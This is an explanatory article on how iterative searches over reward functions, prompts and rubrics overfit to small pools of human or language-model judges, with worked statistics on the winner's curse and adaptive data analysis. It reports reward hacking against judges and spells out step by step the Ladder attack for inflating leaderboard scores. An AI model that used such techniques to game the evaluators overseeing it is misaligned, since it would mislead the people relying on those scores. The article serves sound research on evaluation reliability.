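# Overfitting to a small evaluator pool in iterative objective search

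## What is an objective search, and when has it overfitted to its evaluators?

An objective search is a way to work out what to ask of an AI system when nobody can specify it correctly at the first attempt. A program proposes candidate objectives, evaluators score the behaviour each one produces, and the program keeps the best and proposes again. The objective can be a scoring formula, a grading rubric, a prompt or a longer written specification. Scoring is expensive and tedious, so the same few people or models may do all of it. The search can then overfit to this evaluator pool, which means it ends with an objective that suits those evaluators and hardly anyone else.

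Suppose a team wants a simulated car to drive well. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. A reward function, a short piece of code, computes that reward from what the car is doing, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting points for jerky steering. Nobody on the team knows how many points to subtract for jerky steering, though all of them can tell a pleasant ride from an unpleasant one. So they have a language model write sixteen reward functions, train one car on each and record half a minute of its driving. Three judges watch the videos in pairs and pick the better of each pair, and a chess-style rating formula turns their picks into a score for each car. The language model then alters or combines the best-scoring reward functions, the team trains sixteen new cars, and the same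 three judges compare the new videos. After seven rounds, the team keeps the reward function with the highest score. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) used a loop much like this one, with ten human raters per round instead of three.

A candidate is one objective being tried, or the video it leads to. The three judges are the panel, and the pool is everyone the team draws its panels from. In this example the pool and the panel are the same three judges, because the team never asks anyone else. The search is adaptive, which means that what it tries in each round depends on the scores from earlier rounds. Any of the three could be a language-model judge, which is a language model that receives the material with grading instructions and returns a score or a preference.

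### The four parts of a score

What the team wants is safe, comfortable driving over thousands of hours. Call that target quality. What it gets is a score from people who watched thirty seconds, and the score breaks down like this:

score = target quality + shared error + judge-specific error + noise

Noise is error that changes when the same judge scores the same video again, perhaps because the judge was tired the first time. Judge-specific error persists when the judge scores the video again, but most other viewers don't share it. For example, one of the three judges gets carsick and marks down every car that brakes late, even when it does so safely. Shared error also persists, but every available judge has it. If a car tends to nearly hit cyclists just outside the frame, none of the judges can see this, so they all score the car too high.

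If the same panel scores every candidate, a judge who is equally strict with all of them does not change the ranking. Only errors that favour some candidates over others matter to the search.

As a made-up example, suppose the team's original reward function is worth 6.0 on a ten-point scale and every check gives it that score. The panel gives the winner of the search 7.5.

| Who or what scores the winner | Average score | Gain over the original | What drops out |
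|---|---|---|---|
| The panel, during the search | 7.5 | 1.5 | nothing |
| The same panel, many times over | 7.2 | 1.2 | noise (0.3) |
| Many new judges from the same population | 6.6 | 0.6 | judge-specific error (0.6) |
| Long-run driving records, on the same scale | 6.2 | 0.2 | shared error (0.4) |

The winner's panel score exceeds its target quality by 1.3 points. Each check removes one part of this overstatement and leaves the parts below unchanged.

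Re-scoring takes the least work of any check, but it addresses only noise, which can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers fifty times, and on average 13.6% of a model's verdicts went against its own majority. Both models are now old, and the pairs were deliberately close. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, which may have caused some of the flips.

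A judge can be consistent and still be biased. *Reels-RSI* (2026) gives an example from a search over programs, not objectives, in which a loop rewrites the program behind a set of explainer videos. The researchers compared the old and new versions three more times, with the same judge and no changes to the videos. The new version won on 8 of 8 topics every time. But it won all 24 votes when it was shown second and only 14 of 24 when it was shown first. Much of the apparent unanimity came from a consistent bias toward the second video, which repetition alone would never have exposed.

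Statistics computed from a single judge's verdicts can also miss that judge's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers whose correct marks were known in advance. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it did not distinguish flawed marking from perfect marking. Comparing the two sets of marks directly showed that the model credited 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out and almost never denied a point that was there.

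Detecting judge-specific error requires changing the judge. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and graded one another and themselves. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last on the average of all five judges' scores but tied for first on its own. The choice of judge also matters in a related setting, where a model trains on the judge's verdicts and the rubric stays fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same small model with the same rubric under five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on a medical benchmark before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the judge. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about as large as the gain under the worst judge.

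Averaging over a panel shrinks such errors slowly. If the judges' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of one point, the error in the average of three judges still has a standard deviation of 0.58 points.

Shared error is the hardest part to find, because evaluators can agree whether they are all right or all wrong in the same way. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive linear relation). In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where twelve language models scored the same responses, the average correlation between two judges was 0.609. Some of that comes from real differences in quality that both judges detected, and some may come from shared biases, but the correlation doesn't separate the two.

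Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used simulated ratings so that the judges' biases were known in advance. Three simulated language-model judges scored 120 written requests from 0 to 5, and all three had a built-in bias toward longer requests. Repeated runs of one judge agreed almost perfectly, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Varying the prompts and models exposed the judges' individual quirks, and the reliability of a single judge with a single prompt fell to 0.74. Neither check revealed the shared length bias. The judges' scores also correlated with human ratings at 0.88, which looked excellent. The bias appeared only when Kishore tested whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. The gap widened by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, about nine and a half words. Finding an error that all the judges share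 therefore requires evidence from outside the pool, and a test of that evidence for the specific error.

In practice, the boundary between shared and judge-specific error is blurry, because judges from the same model family tend to share more errors than judges from different families. The four-part split assigns each error to either one judge or all of them, which is good enough for defining the problem.

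### What counts as overfitting to the pool

A search has overfitted to its evaluator pool when the panel's scores show a gain that new evaluators from the intended population do not confirm. The intended population is whoever the team set out to satisfy, such as all adult passengers or any competent language-model judge. A fair comparison starts from the gain that remains when the original panel scores again, because a gain due to lucky first scores would disappear with that panel too. In the invented figures above, 1.2 points remain after re-scoring and new judges confirm 0.6 of them, so half of the remaining gain came from fitting the three people on the panel. Establishing this takes more than one new judge, because each has their own quirks.

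The definition depends on a population of judges that somebody has to name. If the driving team's judges are all engineers at the company, and other engineers there like the winning car just as much, the search has generalised to engineers. If passengers then hate the car, the team chose the wrong population, and adding more engineers would not have helped. The choice of population also affects measured reliability. Kishore's three judges with four prompts reach a reliability of 0.93 if they stand for any capable model, and 0.98 if the claim covers only those three models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that no published benchmark scored by language models states which judges its results are meant to generalise to.

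Reward hacking is the wider term for behaviour that raises a score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It overlaps with overfitting to the pool when the flaw is specific to one judge. When evaluators share the flaw, new ones make the same error, so the test for overfitting misses the problem even though target quality stays the same or drops. For example, a car that keeps its near misses out of the frame would also score well with new viewers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a prompt search in commercial use. One rewrite of the prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Only a second judge could show whether the bias was specific to that model or common to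 language-model judges.

A search can also overfit to its test items. The driving team might film every car on the same two streets and end up with a reward function that suits only those streets. The standard protection is holdout data, which is kept out of the search and used only to check its result. In *Reels-RSI*, the new videos scored 3.5 points higher than the old ones on the topics that the loop had used and 1.9 points lower on held-out topics. Individual topics swung by up to ten points, so this is only a hint of overfitting to topics. It cannot be a sign of overfitting to the judge, because the judge was the same throughout. Wahi notes that testing on fresh inputs with the same biased judge can catch memorised cases but still miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any input.

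Using a single judge creates a risk of overfitting but doesn't prove that it happened, because some results hold up under a new evaluator. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search for a better prompt under a language-model judge. A model from another company then scored the original and winning prompts on 12 tasks that the search had not used. The gain was 0.129 under the new judge and 0.069 under the old one, so the improvement held up with both new tasks and a new evaluator, though 12 tasks is a small sample. *ActReview* (2026) reports a similar result for training a model to write peer reviews. The project had used GPT-5.4 repeatedly, and the researchers worried that they had tuned the model to that judge's preferences. Claude, which was not used in the training, and human annotators compared the same 200 cases and reached results similar to GPT-5.4's.

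### Two samples, not one

Any score in a search depends on a sample of items and a sample of evaluators. If the driving team films each car on a hundred streets instead of two, it learns far more about how the car handles streets, but its sample of evaluators is still three people.

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. A memory researcher who tests volunteers on a list of words has sampled both people and words. If the conclusion is supposed to hold for new people and new words, an analysis that ignores one of the two samples produces too many false positives, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. Enlarging one sample does not make up for the other being too small. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that as participants are added, the chance of detecting a real effect typically levels off at a maximum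 that depends on the stimuli (here, the words) and may be low.

Anand worked out the same arithmetic for language-model judges. Suppose J judges each score every candidate on I items, R times per item. The error in comparing candidates, expressed as a variance (the square of a standard deviation), is

error variance = a/I + b/J + c/(I × J) + d/(I × J × R)

Here *a* measures how much the candidates' relative standing shifts from item to item, *b* how much it shifts from judge to judge, *c* how much it depends on particular pairings of item and judge, and *d* the noise. As the number of items *I* grows, every term shrinks towards zero except *b/J*, which does not depend on *I*. With a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling that adding items cannot raise. On MT-Bench, with scores on a 0–5 rubric, Anand put that ceiling at 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately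 weak one, and at 0.798 for the six current models among them. The conventional minimum for a usable measurement is 0.8.

Human raters also carry the same habits from item to item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that three to five raters per item is common. They resampled a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and tested whether a slightly degraded model came out worse than an intact one. When they drew raters afresh for every conversation, as if habits did not carry over, the p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) was 0.019. When they kept each rater's habits intact across conversations, it was 0.045, so ignoring those habits had made the evidence look stronger than it was. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable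 Significance Testing?* (2024), nearly all significance tests used in AI evaluation account only for the variation between inputs.

The ceiling rose to 0.986 when Anand had judges pick the better of two answers, in both orders, instead of giving each answer a mark, and one judge was then practically enough. This is encouraging for the driving team, whose judges also compare pairs, but there are two reservations. First, Anand's judges compared a fixed set of systems that had not been adjusted to please them, whereas a search keeps changing its candidates toward what the panel rewards and may reach cases where the panel's preferences are unusual. Second, the figure measures how well one judge stands in for other judges, so an error they all share would not lower it.

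## How far does picking the best candidate inflate a small panel's score?

A search keeps whichever candidate scores highest, and that score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the driving team's first sixteen cars all drive equally well. Their scores still differ, because the judges are inconsistent and some cars happen to suit these three people. The top car's score is therefore too high, even if the judges are right on average about every car.

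This is the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field worth the same to all of them, the company that overestimates its value the most tends to win and overpay. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when no single estimate is biased.

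Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that if scores are right on average, the winning car's score is on average at least as high as its target quality. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best car's score, while its target quality is no higher. The winner's score therefore exceeds its target quality by at least as much as the best car's score exceeds its own. Since the error in the best car's score averages zero, the winner's overstatement averages at least zero. The proof works for any distribution of errors, whether or not they are independent.

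As Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the top scorer's estimate is too optimistic, but picking that candidate may still be the right decision.

### The overstatement after one round

Estimating the size of the effect requires stronger assumptions. Suppose a panel scores K candidates whose target quality is normally distributed with variance t². The error in the panel's average score is also normally distributed, with mean zero and variance v, and is independent of quality and across candidates. Let m_K be the average value of the highest of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred.

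A candidate's score is its quality plus the panel's error, so the variance of the scores is t² + v. The winner's score is therefore on average m_K × √(t² + v) above that of a typical candidate. The errors supply a fraction v/(t² + v) of the variance, and with normal distributions they also supply that fraction of the winner's lead, on average. Multiplying the lead by the fraction gives

overstatement = m_K × v / √(t² + v)

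The rest of the lead, m_K × t² / √(t² + v), reflects a real difference in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also divides the effect of selection between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) give equivalent formulas.

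Suppose there are a hundred candidates with t = 1, and independent judges whose errors each have variance 1. Averaging the scores of J judges reduces the error variance to 1/J.

| Judges | Winner's panel score | Winner's target quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.24 |

All figures are in standard deviations of target quality, measured from the average candidate. With one judge, half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Adding judges makes the winner's score less inflated and helps the panel pick a better candidate. Perfect judges would pick the best of the hundred candidates, whose quality is 2.51 on average. The winner's quality falls short of that by 0.74 with one judge, 0.34 with three and 0.12 with ten.

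These are different losses, and the literature doesn't always distinguish them. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists several definitions of the winner's curse, including one that subtracts the value of the truly best option from the winner's estimate. That definition gives 1.04 for the single judge instead of 1.77. A team that wants to know how good its chosen car is needs the 1.77 figure.

The overstatement also depends on how much the candidates differ in true quality. If they are all equally good, t is zero and the whole lead is error. Arbuzov works through an example with a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. Each judge's scores combine a persistent taste for or against each model (standard deviation 0.5) with noise (standard deviation 1). One judge overstates the winner's score by 2.09 on this scale, and ten judges with unrelated tastes overstate it by 0.66.

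When three options are equally good, the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 error standard deviations. Real differences reduce this overstatement, to 0.54 when the true values are one error standard deviation apart. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 for that second case, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the figure to a fault in their simulation. With the same spacing, the decision maker picks the truly best option 73% of the time, so a search can usually choose correctly and still report much too large a gain.

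This suggests that the problem gets relatively worse as a search matures. Later candidates are often small changes to an already good parent, so they tend to differ less in quality than early ones, but the panel's errors don't necessarily shrink too.

Smith and Winkler recommend discounting the estimates before believing them. In the normal model, the team would multiply the winner's lead by t²/(t² + v), which halves it in the one-judge example. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to know these quantities, and re-scoring by the same judge reveals only the noise.

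### A hundred candidates or a million

Testing more candidates increases the overstatement, but slowly. For a standard normal variable, the chance of a draw above some high value *x* falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so each further increase of the same size takes a much larger batch. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives m_K as 2.25 for 50 draws, 3.04 for 500, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. In the three-judge example, going from a hundred candidates to a million, ten thousand times as many, raises the overstatement from 0.72 to 1.40, which is slightly less than double.

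Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard argument that yields the general rule. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the highest draw cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of λ times all K draws. Each term in that sum averages e^(λ²/2). The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms gives

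m_K ≤ (ln K)/λ + λ/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). The overstatement therefore grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of K. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a bound of the same order for judges with correlated errors in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. At practical values of K, √(2 ln K) overestimates m_K. DasGupta and colleagues find that it gives 2.80 for 50 draws, where the exact value is 2.25, and 5.26 for a million draws, where the exact value is 4.86.

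Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it can already be large after the first few dozen. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high. The versions may have differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead may have been real. To test the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

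Aouad and colleagues give some evidence that the normal model reasonably describes selection among language-model outputs. They used a large reward model (a model trained to score answers) in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and used each to select the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best real gain grew with the number of comparisons almost exactly as the square root of a logarithm. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. They conclude that the task resembles picking from independent normal draws with noisy feedback. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the experiment measured real gains, not overstatement, so its support for the formula is indirect.

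Hu and Tang tested the formula more directly, in a search over prompts. A small language model rewrote its own instructions, four versions per round, and the search scored each version on a few questions with known answers. No judges were involved, so the errors came from the small sample of questions. Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 other questions to see how much of a winner's lead was real. With 16 questions, the winner's real lead over the average version in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the language model and task. The normal model predicted that fraction with an average error of 6.4 percentage points across nine settings and several sample sizes. It overestimated the fraction when a few rewrites were terrible, because those versions make the spread in quality look large without helping to tell the good ones apart.

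### What repeated rounds add

The formula applies to a single batch of candidates that haven't already gone through selection. In a search, the next batch is generated from the winner, and the effect on the error in the winner's score depends on the kind of error.

If a car won because a judge was tired, its descendants don't inherit that luck. But if its gentle braking suited a carsick judge, the next cars will probably brake gently too, and the same judge will reward them again and prefer any that brake even more gently. Arbuzov points out more generally that a judge's persistent error affects the outcome each time that judge returns. Noise, such as the effect of a judge's tiredness, slows the search by making it pick the wrong parent more often, but only the last round's noise remains in the final score.

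Hu and Tang's runs show errors building up in this way, although they reused a set of questions rather than a panel. With 16 questions, the measured gain of a new version adopted in the first round was too high by 9.1 percentage points on average, close to the 9.0 that their model predicted. By rounds 11 to 20, the accumulated overstatement was 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

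The inflation built up more slowly than simple addition would suggest. With 16 questions, a change overstated its gain by 5.2 points when the version it replaced had itself won an earlier round, compared with the 9.7 points that the model gave for fresh versions. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky winner is harder to replace, because a rewrite that doesn't inherit the luck has to be better by more than the luck added to the winner's score. How much this slows the build-up depends on how much of the error is inherited.

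Keeping only candidates that score higher than their parent causes a separate problem when most new candidates are actually worse, as they were for Hu and Tang after the first rewrite. Suppose a candidate is one error standard deviation worse than its parent. It can replace the parent only if luck adds more than one standard deviation to its score, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the luck averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the search records a gain of 0.53 standard deviations even though the new candidate is 1 standard deviation worse.

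An invented linear model makes the inheritance of judges' tastes easier to follow. It is an illustration and does not come from published work. Describe each car by a list of numbers *x*, one for each feature, such as how gently it brakes and how widely it takes corners, all measured relative to the original car. Target quality is w·x, which means multiplying each feature by the weight that the whole population gives it and adding up the results. Judge *j* uses somewhat different weights and scores the car as

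score from judge j = (w + u_j)·x

Here u_j holds judge j's personal tastes, which are independent between judges and average to zero across the population. D is the expected squared length of u_j (the sum of its squared entries) and measures how idiosyncratic a typical judge is.

The average of J judges' tastes has an expected squared length of D/J. A search that keeps following the panel's average preference therefore moves partly along *w*, which is what everyone wants, and partly along the tastes that these particular judges have left over after averaging. When there are many features, the leftover tastes usually point almost at right angles to *w*. Pythagoras's theorem then gives the length of the panel's combined weights as √(|w|² + D/J), where |w| is the length of *w*. Compared with the best possible car that differs from the original by the same amount, the search reaches this share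 of the attainable quality:

share = |w| / √(|w|² + D/J)

If |w|² = 1, D = 9 and J = 3, the share is 1/√4, or one half. After moving a distance *r* from the original car, a search with a perfect panel would have gained *r* in target quality. This search has gained *r*/2, but the panel scores the gain at 2*r*, four times the true value. The search would reach 32% of the attainable quality with one judge and 71% with nine. Reaching 90% takes 39 judges.

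The overstatement in this model is r × (D/J) / √(|w|² + D/J). This is the one-round formula with |w|² as the variance of quality, D/J as the variance of the error, and the distance *r* in place of m_K. Unlike m_K, *r* grows with each round. If the features of each new car vary around its parent's with a standard deviation of 1, each round moves the search about m_K further in the panel's preferred direction. Seven rounds of sixteen cars move it 12.4 units from the start, whereas training all 112 cars in one batch and picking the best would move it about 2.5.

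| | Real gain | Gain according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| One batch of 112 cars | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Seven rounds of 16 cars | 6.2 | 24.7 |

Repeated selection improves the cars much more than a single batch does, and it inflates the score in the same proportion. As long as the panel stays the same, the overstatement grows steadily with the number of rounds, but only as √(log K) with the number of candidates K in each round. More rounds never raise the share of attainable quality, because the panel's preferred direction does not change.

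The model omits shared error and assumes that a search can move freely in whatever direction the panel prefers. Hu and Tang found that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on their parent. The driving team's judges compare pairs of videos, and neither this model nor Arbuzov's covers ratings built from pairwise comparisons.

More seriously, quality in the model never stops rising, whereas a car that brakes ever more gently will eventually fail to stop in time. Gao and colleagues saw real quality rise and then fall as they selected harder against a trained reward model. They note that the normal model cannot produce this fall, because in it a higher score always means higher quality on average. When they picked the best of *n* answers, real quality followed the curve d(α − βd), where *d* measures how far selection had shifted the answers and α and β are constants. The linear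 model would give a curve of the same shape if moving away from the original car also caused a hidden loss of quality that grew with the square of the distance. This could happen with ordinary judges if they all missed that loss.

Errors may also be larger where nobody has checked the scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a prediction model is accurate on past data, but the option it recommends lies where data are sparse, and none of the promised benefit is real. A panel that judges ordinary driving well could make similar errors on the strange cars that a long search produces, which would make D a poor guide to what happens later.

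Even for ordinary candidates, the result depends heavily on D, and the value of 9 is pessimistic. At that value, two judges' scores would correlate at only 0.1. If everything the judges had in common were target quality, the average correlation of 0.609 in *Agents-as-Peers* would put D at about 0.64. Three such judges would reach 91% of the attainable quality and overstate the gain by about a fifth. These figures are probably too optimistic, since some of the agreement may be shared error and the responses had not been optimized against those judges.

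## What more can a search extract when it sees each score before the next try?

So far the search has used scores only to decide which candidate to keep. But the losing cars' scores also carry information about the judges. A search that keeps every score can learn what these three judges like and design a car to their taste, one that chance alone would almost never produce.

Statisticians and computer scientists study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which someone chooses each question to ask of a data set after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Their data points are usually things like patients or photographs, so applying their results to judges takes an extra step.

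### Significant results from random numbers

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how badly a second look at the same data can mislead. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with unrelated random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations for it. He fitted a linear regression, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the other columns, and kept the columns that looked even weakly related to the outcome (a p-value below 0.25). Then he fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows, using only those columns.

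Freedman repeated this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it a thousand times. The p-value for the model as a whole averaged 0.50 in the first regression, which is normal for noise, and 0.011 in the second, which most researchers would call significant. About a quarter of the columns pass the filter by luck, so the second regression typically had about a dozen. A dozen random columns chosen without the filter would account for about 12% of the variation in the outcome, but the ones that passed it accounted for 31%.

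The second test would have been correct if Freedman had named those dozen columns before seeing the data, but it doesn't account for the 38 he dropped. A medical researcher can easily do the same thing. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a study that records hundreds of foods, keeps the ones that correlate with blood pressure, and then tests a model built from them on the same patients.

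Holdout data is the standard protection against overfitting, but it stops working if the analyst reuses it repeatedly. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 data points for training and 10,000 as a holdout. Each point had 10,000 random attributes and a label, +1 or −1, that was effectively a coin flip. The analyst measured how each attribute correlated with the label and kept it only if the correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 (one standard deviation) from zero in each. The analyst then predicted each point's label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations.

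The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier can beat 50% on coin flips. This happened even though every attribute had passed a check on separate data. The classifier scored about the same on the training data, so comparing the two scores did not reveal the overfitting.

A short calculation reproduces the 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and their correlation with the holdout labels averages about 0.015. Over 500 attributes, these correlations shift the total by 7.6 toward the correct label. The total has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4, so its mean is 7.6/22.4 = 0.34 standard deviations above zero. If the total is normally distributed, it favors the correct label 63% of the time. Each attribute overfitted only slightly, but the analyst had selected 500 whose errors were all in the same direction.

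### Why the usual margin of error fails

Suppose every answer lies between 0 and 1 and the *n* data points are independent random draws from the population. For a question fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average can stray) puts the chance that the sample average misses the true average by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2ε²n). For *k* questions fixed in advance, the chance of at least one such miss is at most *k* times as large. If the analyst accepts a total failure probability of δ, solving for ε gives

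margin of error = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so a modest sample can answer an enormous number of them.

The inequality works because, for any given question, few samples are misleading. But every sample is misleading about some question, and earlier answers can help an analyst find it. For example, the answer to "Is this person one of the hundred in the study?" is yes for everyone in the sample and almost nobody else. To ask it, the analyst must know who is in the study, which earlier answers can reveal. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that about as many questions as there are data points, all fixed in advance, can be enough to reconstruct nearly the whole sample. The answer to the next question can then be badly wrong. If the analyst always receives exact sample averages,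 the amount of data needed for reliable answers grows in proportion to the number of questions, as it would if every question got a fresh sample.

The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues also uses a counting argument to show where the extra error comes from. Suppose everything the analyst has learned so far fits into *b* bits. The analyst can then have learned at most 2^b different things, so there are at most 2^b possible next questions. Someone could have listed them all before collecting the data. The formula for fixed questions therefore still holds, provided *k* counts every question the analyst might have asked, including those that other answers would have prompted.

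### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that makes full use of the scores. Their setting is a competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. Participants submit a list of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how well each list matches a hidden set of *n* correct ones. With yes-or-no labels, the attack goes as follows:

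1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
4. Submit a final list that gives, for each label, the majority answer among the kept lists.

The attacker never looks at the data. With 4,000 hidden labels, a random list gets 50% right, give or take 0.8 percentage points, and the lists the attacker keeps average 50.6%. On each hidden label, the kept lists are therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote among them is right more often than a typical kept list.

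We can estimate the size of the effect with a normal approximation. Each kept list is right on a given hidden label with probability about 0.5 + 0.4/√n, and roughly *k*/2 lists vote. When *k* is well below *n*, the majority vote's expected accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.23 × √(k/n). The table compares this attack with submitting the same random lists and keeping the best one, for 4,000 hidden labels. The table uses the full normal approximation because the short formula is too high when *k* exceeds *n*.

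| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy of either on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.8% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 500 | 52.4% | 57.9% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% | 50% |

Picking the best list inflates the leaderboard score slowly, by order √(log k/n), as in the winner's curse. Blum and Hardt prove that combining the lists inflates it by order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3. They also ran the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score became more and more inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

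Only the last submission is adaptive. The attacker could have written all the random lists before the competition opened, so the formula for fixed questions covers every one of them. The final list depends only on whether each random list got at least half the answers right. These *k* yes-or-no results have 2^k possible patterns, so there are up to 2^k possible final lists. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to *k*, which is why √(log k/n) becomes √(k/n).

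Rounding the scores does little to stop this attack. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, but the attack works with scores accurate only to within about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Blum and Hardt prove that even without adaptivity, no method of estimating the scores can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n). Better methods can therefore at most close the gap between the two rates.

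### What no method can guarantee

A competition organiser can add random noise to each reported average to hide the quirks of the sample. In their 2014 paper, Dwork and colleagues proved that a simple version of this can answer about *n*² adaptive questions accurately, compared with only about *n* when the averages are exact. Another of their methods can answer a nearly exponential number, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Thresholdout and the Ladder, two procedures for protecting a holdout, also limit what each answer reveals.

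Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no computationally efficient method for answering adaptively chosen questions can stay accurate on more than about n³ of them. In their proof, an analyst recovers the hidden data points one at a time, spending about n² questions on each. Once the analyst knows nearly all of them, the method has only a few unknown points left to work with, so the analyst can easily find a question it gets wrong. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding noise achieves, apart from logarithmic factors.

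Both results assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The results also assume that the data has enough attributes to allow far more kinds of data point than the sample could cover, and that the analyst is an adversary who already knows the population and is trying to make the method fail. Steinke and Ullman can drop the assumption about one-way functions if each data point has on the order of n² attributes, and then even unlimited computing power doesn't help the method.

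An analyst who already knew the population would have no honest reason to ask about it. The theorems therefore show only that no efficient method can protect against every possible analyst, and they don't establish how much an ordinary analyst overfits.

### Judges as data points

In an objective search, each judge corresponds to a data point and each candidate to a question. A judge's score for a car is that data point's answer, the panel's average score is the sample average, and the average score from the whole intended population is the true answer. The sample size *n* is the number of judges, no matter how many streets each one watches.

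In these terms, the leaderboard attack looks a lot like ordinary practice. The driving team tries a batch of reward functions, keeps the ones its panel liked, and has a language model combine them. Nobody intends to exploit the judges, but the combination can accumulate small preferences that these three people happen to share, much as the majority vote accumulates small advantages on the hidden labels.

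The leaderboard's random lists contain no real information, so the attacker's whole gain is false, but a panel's scores usually reflect some real quality too. The invented linear model from earlier, with three judges and D = 9, illustrates this case. Suppose the cars vary in 100 independent features, and the team trains one batch of 112. It could keep the best car, or it could use all 112 scores to build one more, by multiplying each car's features by its score and adding up the results. The team would then scale this new car so that it differs from the original by as much as a typical car in the batch does.

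| | Real gain | Gain according to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 112 cars | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| One more car built from all 112 scores | 3.6 | 14.5 |

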